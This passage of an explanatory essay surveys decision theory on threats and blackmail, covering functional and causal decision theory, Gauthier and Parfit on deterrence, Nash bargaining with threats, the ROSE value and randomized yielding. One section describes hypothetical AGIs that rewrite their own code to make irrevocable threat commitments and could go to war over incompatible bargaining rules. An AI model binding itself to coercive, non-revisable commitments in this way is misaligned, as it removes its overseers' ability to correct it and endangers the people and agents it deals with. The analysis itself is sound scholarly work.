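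Accuracy alone also isn't enough, because *r* and *s* have to be the rates that this particular target would face under each policy, and a threatener can be accurate for reasons unrelated to her. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take the extra $1,000 and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictions are very good, but they don't depend on what a blue-eyed FDT agent's procedure outputs, so the agent takes the $1,000 too. Similarly, a blackmailer who selects victims by eye colour will write to a blue-eyed Fiona whatever her policy is, so *r* equals *s* and she should pay any demand smaller than the harm. The same applies to the extortionist who mails a million addresses, so with him Fiona reasons exactly as Carl does.

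Real threateners don't always carry out the harm. If a refusal leads to it with probability *k*, a refuser expects to lose *rkH*, and the condition becomes

*r* / *s* < *C* / (*kH*)

If a blackmailer carries out only half of the threats that are refused, the ratio at which refusing still makes sense doubles. Once *k* falls below the critical risk, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and refusing is better even if refusers get as many threats as payers. Carl and Eve then refuse as well, because once they have the letter they compare *C* with *kH*. Carl therefore yields only to credible threats, so it's also wrong to say that CDT agents always give in.

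Threats can also come more than once, in which case *r* and *s* are the expected numbers of threats over the target's lifetime, and *s can* be greater than 1. If her refusals keep the expected number at 0.01, she still expects to lose $10,000 by refusing in Mechanical Blackmail. A payer loses more than that only if she expects more than ten demands of $1,000, which is quite possible if blackmailers talk to each other.

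## Whether refusing is still rational once the threat has been made

A refuser occasionally has to pay for her policy. If the blackmailer who rarely misjudges Fiona does misjudge her, she should still refuse under FDT, although refusing will cost her $1,000,000 and paying would cost only $1,000. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents who are disposed to refuse receive fewer threats, and so do better.
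2. If a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it.
3. So refusing is rational, even when it brings on the harm.

The first premise is often true, but it supports FDT less than it seems to. Philosophers have mostly disputed the second premise, beginning with debates about nuclear threats long before FDT was proposed.

### Do refusers do better?

As Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, whether refusing does better depends on whom we compare. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do far better. Over whole lifetimes, we also count the letters that never came, and Fiona, who refuses, does slightly better on average than Carl, who pays. Schwarz thinks the second comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but he denies that it settles what the agent should do once she has the letter.

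Even the engineer would need to know what kind of world the agent will live in. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a world in which people burn FDT's followers at the stake. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post from June 2026, suggests the actual world as another example, because anyone who adopts FDT around academic philosophers will look silly to them and feel sad about it.

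FDT's defenders reply that such worlds are unfair, because they penalise an agent for her theory whatever she chooses, which could be done to any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. MacAskill complains that they never define this class. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggests a definition that covers part of it: problems that can be drawn as a tree, with branches for the agent's moves and for chance, and payoffs at the tips. Such a tree can't represent a punishment that depends on the agent's theory rather than her moves. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected payoff in the tree, so no other theory can beat it there. Demski concedes that this doesn't cover games with several players, which is a serious gap here, because a threat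 involves two. The result applies to a blackmailer who reacts mechanically to his predictions, but not to one who is choosing a policy of his own.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents do worse without anyone punishing them. A woman knows that having a child would make her miserable, but she has reason to think that her father once faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been to stay childless, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT she should have the child, while a follower of CDT stays childless and happy. Commenters on Schwarz's post objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on *his* father's choice, and so on. Schwarz answered that the woman only needs some reason to believe that he faced it. Settling this would require an exact account of what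 else would change if FDT gave a different output, and nobody in the exchange had one.

A more practical objection is that an agent can refuse threats without following FDT. Schwarz points out that blackmailers would also tend to avoid a vengeful CDT agent, who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit. In the threat with payoffs of −3 and −10, a target who gets more than 7 units of satisfaction from defying the threatener refuses by ordinary causal reasoning, and a threatener who knows this leaves her alone. One commenter objected that this makes up for a bad strategy by changing the agent's goals, and so gives up any standard for judging strategies. Pride is also less selective than a policy, since a proud target would defy the extortionist who mails a million addresses even though her refusal does nothing to discourage him, whereas FDT would have her pay. Still, the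 first premise concerns a disposition to refuse, which at least two quite different kinds of agent have.

### A bomb in the box

Schwarz's case against the second premise starts with someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough. If ruin would cost her $100,000, refusers have to attract fewer than one threat for every 100,000 that payers attract. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Perhaps the blackmailer wouldn't have approached her if she were the kind of person who refuses, but he has, and she can't change that now. Schwarz admits that this judgement isn't much of an objection, because FDT's defenders have the opposite one and neither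 side can prove its own from neutral premises.

MacAskill's case Bomb makes the judgement harder to resist. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying she had predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

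FDT recommends taking Left. Like Fiona, the agent sees evidence that her policy has failed, though nobody is threatening her. Compared with a policy of taking Right, a policy of taking Left saves $100 practically every time and leads to burning to death in one case in 10²⁴, so it has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks any theory that recommends Left must be wrong because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should choose the one that brings the most.

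Demski replies that the odds are given in the story, and that by those odds an agent who takes Left is overwhelmingly likely to do better. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about an excellent bet that lost through bad luck. MacAskill finds it strange to judge a choice by the probabilities an agent had before she got her current evidence. If she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches and has since learned that she prefers hummus, she shouldn't order avocado. Demski agrees that she should order hummus, but says that, by her earlier probabilities, the best policy was already to order whichever she turned out to prefer. Most evidence works like this, so UDT usually recommends the same choice as a theory that updates. The recommendations can differ when what the agent sees depends on a prediction of what she would do on seeing it.

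So the sandwich isn't a counterexample, but the comparison with gambling also has a weakness. A gambler who has lost can't get her money back by changing her mind, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box and live. If she does, FDT's defender can truthfully say that she was never the kind of agent who takes Left and that the predictor was right about her, but it's hard to see why that should bother her.

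One reply is that she does have a reason to care, because if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is that agent. If she is, her taking Left will leave the real agent's box empty. A forum user called dxu made the same argument about blackmail, claiming that a target who refuses is very likely a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

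The reply also depends on what the agent cares about. A commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that someone who cares only about herself, and not about her copies, should take Right. If she is the simulation, it ends as soon as she chooses, and if she is real, Left kills her. UDT can't represent these preferences, because it attaches utilities to histories of the whole world, with no marker to show which person in them is her. (If the simulation saw an empty box, then what she does on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and even UDT recommends Right.)

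MacAskill proposes assessing dispositions and acts separately, each by its causal effects. On this view, it may be rational to be disposed to refuse blackmail, but a refusal that brings disaster is still an irrational act. Demski objects that CDT and EDT agents would often pick FDT if they could choose which procedure to run in later problems, while an FDT agent would pick FDT again. He thinks the best procedure, the best policy and the best act should be consistent with one another.

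### The same quarrel over nuclear weapons

FDT closely resembles a theory that David Gauthier defended in *Morals by Agreement*, as Schwarz complained in his referee report. In the 1980s, Gauthier and others asked whether a government could rationally threaten nuclear retaliation when it would have no reason to retaliate if attacked. David Lewis sets out the paradox in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. Idle threats may not deter, so the best way to prevent an attack may be to form a genuine intention to retaliate. Yet if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only inflict further, useless harm.

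Gregory Kavka, in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence", concluded that it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) divides the participants in the debate by whether they accept this possibility. Kavka and Lewis treated whether to make the threat and whether to carry it out as logically independent questions, while Gauthier and Dworkin held that if the threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification. That view in effect applies the second premise to the threatener.

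The most attractive case for the premise involves no threat. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, takes it from Kavka, who drew the opposite conclusion. A rich scholar will put $1,000,000 in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes then that she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning she will either have the money or not, so drinking can't earn her anything. Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink. But then a woman who knows that she is rational can't form the intention, and the scholar, who judges intentions well, won't pay her. Gauthier thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink, because a rational agent shouldn't have to find a way around her own rationality.

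Derek Parfit had attacked this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example about the target of a threat. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) restates the example. Two people on a desert island can each see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. Her only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut. If it's rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, she should keep the coconut and die.

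Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later held that one should act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit responded by changing the story so that ignoring threats once saved the woman's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, she should still keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has benefited her more than it is about to harm her. Parfit then considered a narrower rule, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is good for one to have it. Under this rule, she can hand over the coconut. But a disposition to refuse is mostly useful before the threatener decides, so a rule that drops it afterwards does not help FDT's defenders.

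In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier limits when it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed. Someone who promises to return a neighbour's help with the harvest, and does so, ends up better off than if he had promised nothing, but someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier therefore held that carrying out a threat is rational only as part of a policy that leaves the threatener better off than having no such policy, even after counting the harm he suffers from this failure. No apocalyptic threat passes that test, because carrying it out would harm the threatener more than the policy could ever have benefited him, so Gauthier gave up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

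Gauthier says only in passing that targets might adopt a policy of resistance, but his test is easy to apply to them. Suppose that a target would lose 3 by yielding and 10 if the threat were carried out, and that her policy of refusing has already prevented three demands. Leaving future demands aside, she would have lost 12 without the policy by yielding to all four demands. With it, she loses only 10 by refusing now, so she should refuse. If the policy had prevented only two demands, she would have lost 9 without it, so she should yield. By the same test, Fiona should pay a blackmailer whom she will meet only once, and the agent in Bomb should take Right.

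A threatener who can foresee that such a target would yield in this case has no reason not to threaten her. Gauthier accepted this kind of loss because he had come to think that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time. Under UDT, an agent judges her options from the point before she has any evidence. Schwarz and MacAskill judge them from the moment of choice, and Gauthier's test falls somewhere between the two.

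Parfit thought that a disposition can be rational to acquire even if the acts it leads to are irrational. In an example he calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. This is rational, because the robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. But while the man is mad, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which does nothing to drive the robber away. Parfit objects that on Gauthier's view even acts like this are rational, since they come from an advantageous state of mind.

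The example refutes the second premise as stated, though FDT's defenders can defend a narrower one. The robber isn't responding to a prediction that the man will burn his manuscripts, so imagining a different output there doesn't change what the robber does, and FDT doesn't recommend burning them. FDT recommends an act that harms the agent only when somebody's prediction of that act brings a benefit. The coconut case is therefore the better counterexample, because the threat-fulfiller usually holds back because he expects her to refuse.

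Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan that bears on Demski's claim about which procedure agents would pick. Gauthier had argued that, according to the standard self-interest theory, we should believe his rival theory. Kagan replied that if the standard theory is true, the rival is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. Similarly, a CDT agent would often choose to become an FDT agent, which shows that FDT is useful to her, as MacAskill can grant, but not that refusing is rational. Parfit gives the example of a demon who rewards people for believing that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. That belief would be well worth having even though it is false.

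### Refusal as a commitment

One way out is to give up the second premise but keep the behaviour. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, does this by treating FDT and UDT as theories of what to commit to. Everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse a good predictor's blackmail should do so. The post proposes one general commitment, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes it behaves like an FDT agent from then on. The author ultimately prefers the usual presentation of FDT, but offers this one because it requires sceptics to accept less.

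This reading also concedes a lot, because it treats decision theory as the study of which choices are rational, and the theory of commitment as the study of how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is beneficial. This is close to MacAskill's complaint that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT. The reading also gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to refuse. When a commenter on MacAskill's essay suggested that a selfish agent who takes Right in Bomb has merely failed to make a useful commitment, another replied that since she did fail to make it, Right is rational for her. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it doesn't require an earlier commitment. That matters in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher copies the agent before it can rewrite itself. The post sets such cases aside for humans, on the ground that nobody has yet predicted humans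 closely enough for it to matter.

It's also unclear whether an agent can bind herself just by deciding to. The post compares the commitment to telling oneself to get up early, which does sometimes work. Gauthier thought that a rational agent can't sincerely intend an act that she expects to have no good reason to perform. Parfit thought people could acquire dispositions that they considered irrational, though perhaps only by drastic means such as drugs or hypnosis. In the post's version of Bomb, the agent reaches for the safe box and stops, because she would hate herself for betraying her past self. Her commitment then looks much like Schwarz's vengeful streak. She cares so much about being loyal to her past self that even CDT might tell her to keep the commitment.

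### When the predictor is never wrong

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never writes to someone who would refuse to pay, so a target who gets the letter can be certain that she will pay. In January 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued from this that the blackmail case in which FDT does worse than CDT is impossible and can't count against FDT. Demski similarly asks that a decision problem come with some procedure for putting agents into it. There is no such procedure for a refuser and a perfect blackmailer, and he counts this in favour of refusing, since refusing keeps the bad situation from arising. Schwarz replied to the commenter that his predictors were always meant to be fallible, so an FDT agent could get the letter.

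The commenter is right about a strictly perfect predictor. But a target holding a letter can be more certain that the letter exists than that the blackmailer is perfect. Suppose that before the letter arrives, she thinks there is a 99% chance that he is nearly perfect and would threaten only one refuser in a million, and a 1% chance that he writes to everybody. If she is sure that she is a refuser, then once the letter arrives, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that he writes to everybody, and so that his threat didn't depend on whether she would refuse.

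A good policy allows for this before any letter comes. With those beliefs, a refuser has just over a 1% chance of being threatened, and a payer is practically certain to be threatened. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the refuser's chance is less than 0.1% of the payer's, so FDT and UDT both recommend paying. Another commenter made the general point to Schwarz in 2022 that if a blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of what they are like, an FDT agent pays when the demand is small enough.

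Alice threatens Bob with a loss of $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. His threshold is higher, at 10%, so with the same beliefs about Alice, FDT and UDT would have him refuse. By the time he hears from her, he is almost certain that she would have threatened him whatever his policy was. If she carries out her threats, refusing will cost him $9,000 more than paying, and it will probably discourage nobody. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of FDT-like theories from July 2026, grants that they can look irrational "in the odd branch", and explains that this is because a predictor turns a decision into a game. Bob is in such a branch, and Schwarz would tell him to pay.

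## When both sides commit

Bob's policy of refusing threats fails because Alice threatens people whatever their policies are. So far, meeting a threatener like this has been bad luck, but people can also choose to threaten this way. If a target can adopt a policy of refusing every threat, he can also adopt a policy of threatening everyone and punishing every refusal. He can defend it with the same argument, that people who deal with someone like him learn to give in.

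In the threat with payoffs of −3 and −10, the two parties' policies combine as follows, with the target's payoff first.

| | She yields to threats | She refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens only people he expects to yield | −3, +3 | 0, 0 |
| He threatens everyone and punishes every refusal | −3, +3 | −10, −1 |

If her policy is fixed, he never does better in the bottom row than in the top one. The bottom row helps him only if she finds out that he is in it and adjusts. (In terms of the earlier condition, he has made *r* equal to *s*.) Likewise, her policy of refusal helps her only if he finds out about it and adjusts. If neither responds to the other's policy, they end up in the bottom right.

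Game theorists usually study this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| First driver goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A vow to go straight is a threat by the counterfactual test, because a driver would have no reason to go straight if she knew her opponent would never swerve. Both drivers' vows meet this test, so if both follow a rule of never giving in to threats, both go straight.

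A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) described how the reasoning in a game of Chicken becomes circular. If my opponent would swerve for a machine that always goes straight, I should turn myself into that machine. He should do the same if I would swerve for one, so I shouldn't be someone who swerves for it. But that makes me more or less the machine already, and two such machines would crash.

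### The race to commit first

One way out of the circle is to commit before the other driver does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when everyone tries this. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" to mean agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control the others, and in Chicken the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins.

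Whether a commitment comes first depends on when the other agent learns of it. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it knows of when it chooses, so an early commitment is useless if the other side hasn't heard of it. If two agents can predict each other, either can commit before the other exists, and the one that commits after less thinking is in effect earlier. Becoming updateless, in the sense of updateless decision theory (UDT), is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early, before they have thought much about game theory.

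Kokotajlo gives an example with two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then rewrites itself to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

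The two rules often agree, but they can differ. Suppose two AGIs are dividing 10, and one has no use for more than 5. Nash's rule gives each of them 5. The other rule gives each two thirds of the most it could use, so the one with the limit gets 3.33 and the other gets 6.67. If each has adopted the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67, which is 1.67 more than there is to divide, and both have committed to go to war over the difference.

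Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make such stupid commitments. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, so they may commit while they are still fairly ignorant. He thinks people seldom get into fights like this because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. An AGI could make such a vow irrevocable by changing its code, and might also have less reason to fear retaliation. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain.

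*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it has committed itself. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two parties' demands from turning into a disaster. Even the original version didn't specify what an agent should commit to, so two agents that avoided simulating each other could still make incompatible commitments.

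### What an updateless agent gives up

Soto thinks the problem comes from a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. If an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about others, it can respond well to them, but they can exploit the dependence. Ignoring what it learns prevents this exploitation, but the agent may then end up in conflict with another that won't back down. An updateless agent uses its prior to decide how to make this trade-off, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

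Chicken shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose a driver has to choose her policy before she learns anything about her opponent. She believes that a share *w* of drivers go straight no matter what, and that the rest find out her policy and do whatever suits them best. If her policy is to go straight regardless, she expects

−100*w* + 5(1 − *w*)

If her policy is to swerve for anyone who has committed to going straight, the drivers who study her will all commit, so she always swerves and gets −1. Going straight is the better policy if *w* is below 6/105, or about 5.7%. A driver who puts *w* at 10% should therefore be ready to swerve, while one who puts it at 2% should commit, for an expected payoff of 2.9. If two drivers who put it at 2% meet, they both lose 100, even though each chose the best policy given her own prior. This can happen even if they discover each other's commitments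 well before the crash, because each has adopted a policy of not responding to such discoveries.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this misdescribes updatelessness. He said an updateless agent can learn without fear, because it responds to new information in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Information can therefore harm it only if some perverse agent punishes it for knowing something, and that agent ought to lose by doing so. Soto agreed with the definition and said his argument already used it. An updateless driver can adopt the policy "swerve if he has thrown out his wheel", but that policy gives her opponent a reason to throw it out. Whether he loses by doing so depends on how she responds.

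Another commenter suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't rush to commit for fear of what it might work out. But if it calculates that its opponent will go straight, it accepts this as a fact and swerves, so a less scrupulous opponent can exploit it. Soto doubted that everyone else would give up this advantage. The commenter was willing to accept some losses to such opponents because the alternative looked worse.

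Much more intelligent agents might find a way to coordinate, but Soto argues that we would need a further assumption to conclude that they will. As a machine improves, it gets better at beating a human at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Smarter bargainers can likewise find better ways to cooperate and better ways to cheat, and the cooperative ones won't necessarily win out. The comparison is a little unfair to bargaining, since one player's win at Go is always the other's loss, whereas both drivers want to avoid the crash. But that common interest doesn't settle which of them should swerve.

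### How threats move a bargain

If the two sides could agree beforehand on what each should get, neither would need to race. John Nash's theory of bargaining specifies what each should get, but it rewards threats. His first paper on the subject took the outcome of a failed negotiation as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where each side can make that outcome worse for the other.

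Suppose the parties have 10 to divide and will get *d*₁ and *d*₂ if they don't agree. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point. If the first party gets *x*, the second gets 10 − *x*, and Nash's solution is the *x* that maximises the product of their gains:

(*x* − *d*₁)(10 − *x* − *d*₂)

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives

*x* = (10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each party gets 5. If the first party acquires a weapon whose use would reduce the second party's payoff by 5 and his own by 1, the disagreement point moves to (−1, −5). He then gets (10 − 1 + 5)/2 = 7, and the second party gets 3. Each is 8 better off than if the talks had failed, so the bargain is as even as before by Nash's standard, but the first party has gained 2 without having to use the weapon.

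In the formula, the threatener's share depends on *d*₁ − *d*₂, so a threat increases his share whenever it would hurt the target more than it would hurt him, and he gains half the difference. If the target acquires the same weapon, the disagreement point becomes (−6, −6) and they each get 5 again, but a breakdown would now leave them with a combined loss of 12.

Nash modelled this as a game with two main stages, in which the parties first choose their threats and then make their demands. If the demands are incompatible, they have to carry out the threats. The model relies on an outside power to make the threats credible by holding the parties to their word. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) strengthened the case for Nash's solution by developing his suggestion about which equilibrium the parties would reach. They then applied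 similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and found that enforcement was much less of a problem in that setting. So a bargainer can't dismiss the 7 to 3 split as merely a result of assuming that someone will enforce the threats.

Other rules for dividing gains have the same feature. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), a rule for games in which the parties can pay each other. The CoCo value depends on an imaginary contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's. Anyone who expects others to bargain by such a rule has a reason to invent new ways of hurting them.

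### A rule that doesn't reward threats

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is a rule designed to remove this reward. Its main requirement is that the result should stay the same if every party gets a button that destroys some of another party's payoff. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the presser's own payoff and can be combined with any other move.

The rule is simplest when one party makes the decision and the other can only pay. Suppose a farmer can use a field in three ways, which affect the woman next door as follows.

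| The farmer's choice | Farmer | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graze sheep | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Plant an orchard | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Keep pigs by her window | 5 | −10 | −5 |

They should end up with the orchard, but they still have to settle how much she pays him for it. In Nash's theory he threatens her with the pigs, because that option hurts her most relative to him. Their combined payoff is 17 higher with the orchard than with the pigs, and they split this gain equally, which leaves him with 13.5 and her with −1.5. If pigs weren't an option, he would threaten to graze sheep, and they would end up with 9 for him and 3 for her. Being able to threaten her with pigs therefore gains him 4.5, even though he prefers sheep to pigs and will keep neither.

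Under the ROSE value, she considers what he would do if he ignored her, which is to graze sheep and get 6. She offers him 2 (and perhaps a cent more) to plant the orchard, and they finish with 6 each. The pigs don't affect the price. The counterfactual test is now used to set that price, because his fallback is whatever he would have done with no hope of influencing her.

Splitting the gain from the orchard equally would reward him for acquiring tastes that hurt her, though it may seem fairer than letting her keep it all. Starting from the sheep, an equal split gives him 9 and her 3. Suppose his taste for pigs then grows until they are worth 6.01 to him. He would now choose pigs if he ignored her, so the starting point drops to −10 for her, and an equal split gives him about 14. This small change in taste gains him 5, so he has good reason to cultivate it, like the racketeer who learns to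 enjoy burning shops. Under the ROSE value, the same change raises her payment only from 2 to 2.01. He can still profit from a new taste, but only by as much as he comes to enjoy the pigs, however much she hates them.

For cases this simple, provably no other rule meets all five of these requirements: neither party gets less than it could secure alone, the parties waste nothing, duplicate options don't matter, extra options never hurt the party who acts, and the destructive buttons change nothing.

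When both parties have choices, the rule imagines tossing a coin for who moves first. The first mover picks an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The most she can extract is

*S*₁ = the highest value, over her actions, of (the largest total he could then bring about − the largest payoff he could then get for himself)

and *S*₂ is the same with the roles reversed. If *T* is the largest total available, averaging over the coin toss gives her

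*T*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

In the field example, *T* is 12 and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both 6, so she gets 6. The formula also shows why a destructive button is useless. If she destroys 100 of his payoff whatever he does, both terms inside the brackets fall by 100 and *S*₁ stays the same.

A threat that depends on his response still works, though, and most threats in this subject are of this kind. Suppose that, without lowering her own payoff, she can put up a fence that would ruin him if he kept sheep or pigs but leave an orchard unharmed. His best payoff behind the fence is 4, from the orchard, so *S*₁ rises to 12 − 4 = 8. She then gets 7 and he gets 5. She gains 1 whether the fence would reduce his payoff from sheep or pigs by 20 or by 2,000, so the rule rewards her for making the threat but not for making it more severe.

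The rule also assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs and can pay each other in a common currency. Without a common currency, there can be several ROSE solutions, and the parties have to bargain over which to use. Both parties must also accept the rule. A farmer who believes in Nash's theory will hold out for 13.5, and if the other party has bound herself never to pay more than 2, they are in the same position as Kokotajlo's AGIs.

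### Yielding with a set probability

A target can also make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them. This idea goes back to Yudkowsky, and the Ultimatum game illustrates it most simply. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair and the proposer offers her $4, keeping $6. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, she still gets $4 most of the time, but he expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to make the fair offer.

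The same reasoning applies to threats. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target yields, *e* what he loses if he carries out the harm, and *f* what he would get from a fair arrangement without the threat. If she yields with probability *p*, he expects *pg* − (1 − *p*)*e*. This is less than *f* as long as

*p* < (*f* + *e*) / (*g* + *e*)

In Chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each would expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so *f* is 2. A driver who commits to going straight gains 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The limit is therefore 102/105, or about 97%. If the second driver swerves 97% of the time, the first expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 from committing, which is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss.

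Against a driver who has already thrown out his wheel, she loses about 4 on average with this policy, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 100 if she never did. So she gives up about 3 to remove his reason for committing, which he had only because she would otherwise have swerved every time.

The method looks much less attractive when the threatener loses little by carrying out the harm. In the next table, the fair payoff is 0 in every case except Chicken, because a threatener with nothing to offer deserves nothing. The last column gives the target's average loss after a threat, if she yields as often as the limit allows.

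| Case | *g* | *e* | Yield with probability below | Average loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,998 |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 97% | 3.8 |
| Alice's demand on Bob | $1,000 | $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| The threat with payoffs −3 and −10 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 8.25 |

A slight risk of refusal is enough to deter a threatener who would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. But Alice loses only $500 by pressing her button, so Bob has to refuse at least two-thirds of the time, and his average loss is then most of the possible $10,000. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener nothing, *p*, the probability of giving in, falls to 0 and the method becomes plain refusal.

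When randomizing works, it can do better than always paying or always refusing. Fiona paid her blackmailer because he threatened 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, which cost a payer $990 on average and a refuser $10,000. If she instead refuses one time in a thousand, she pays just too rarely to be worth blackmailing. If he notices this and threatens such people only 1% of the time, she loses 1% of $1,998, or about $20 on average. But if he only considers whether she will probably pay, he will treat her as a payer and threaten her 99% of the time, and she will lose about $1,980 on average, twice as much as if she always paid.

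She also needs to know what he stands to gain and lose. Suppose she faces the threat with payoffs −3 and −10 and wrongly believes that he would lose 100 by carrying it out, instead of 1. She yields 97% of the time and he earns about 2.9 per threat, which gives him good reason to threaten her again. He usually wants her to think he would lose little by punishing her, because that makes the threat credible, but once he has bound himself, he would like this target to think he would lose a great deal. The method's supporters advise someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which brings back all the drawbacks of refusing.

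They also advise her to respond to the demand itself and ignore how the threatener came to make it, so that nobody gains by making himself unable to back down. That makes sense if somebody did so in the hope that she would yield. But if the oncoming car is empty and has rolled down a hill, she runs a 3% risk of a crash without discouraging anyone. Similarly, a bank repossesses houses to recover its money when people stop paying their mortgages, so a borrower who skips payments at random to discourage the bank will just lose the house.

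The method was meant for parties who disagree about what is fair, and a modest disagreement does less damage under it than under fixed commitments. If the AGI following the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule demands 6.67 out of 10, the one following Nash's rule can accept just under 75% of the time, avoiding war in those cases. If the first AGI would also lose 10 in a war, the second can accept almost 90% of the time.

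But both sides still lose whenever their ideas of fairness differ. A driver might sincerely believe she deserves the right of way, which would make −1 the fair payoff for her opponent. If he proposes tossing a coin, which is worth 2 to him, then under the formula she should accept with probability below (−1 + 100)/(2 + 100), or about 97%. If refusing means a crash, about one in every 34 of these offers will kill them both. A driver can also use the method only while she still has a steering wheel. The method gives each driver a reason not to throw the wheel out, provided that each expects the other to use the method. A driver who expects her opponent to swerve every time still does best to commit, and if he expects the same of her, they will crash.

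## How a mere hypothesis can act as a threat

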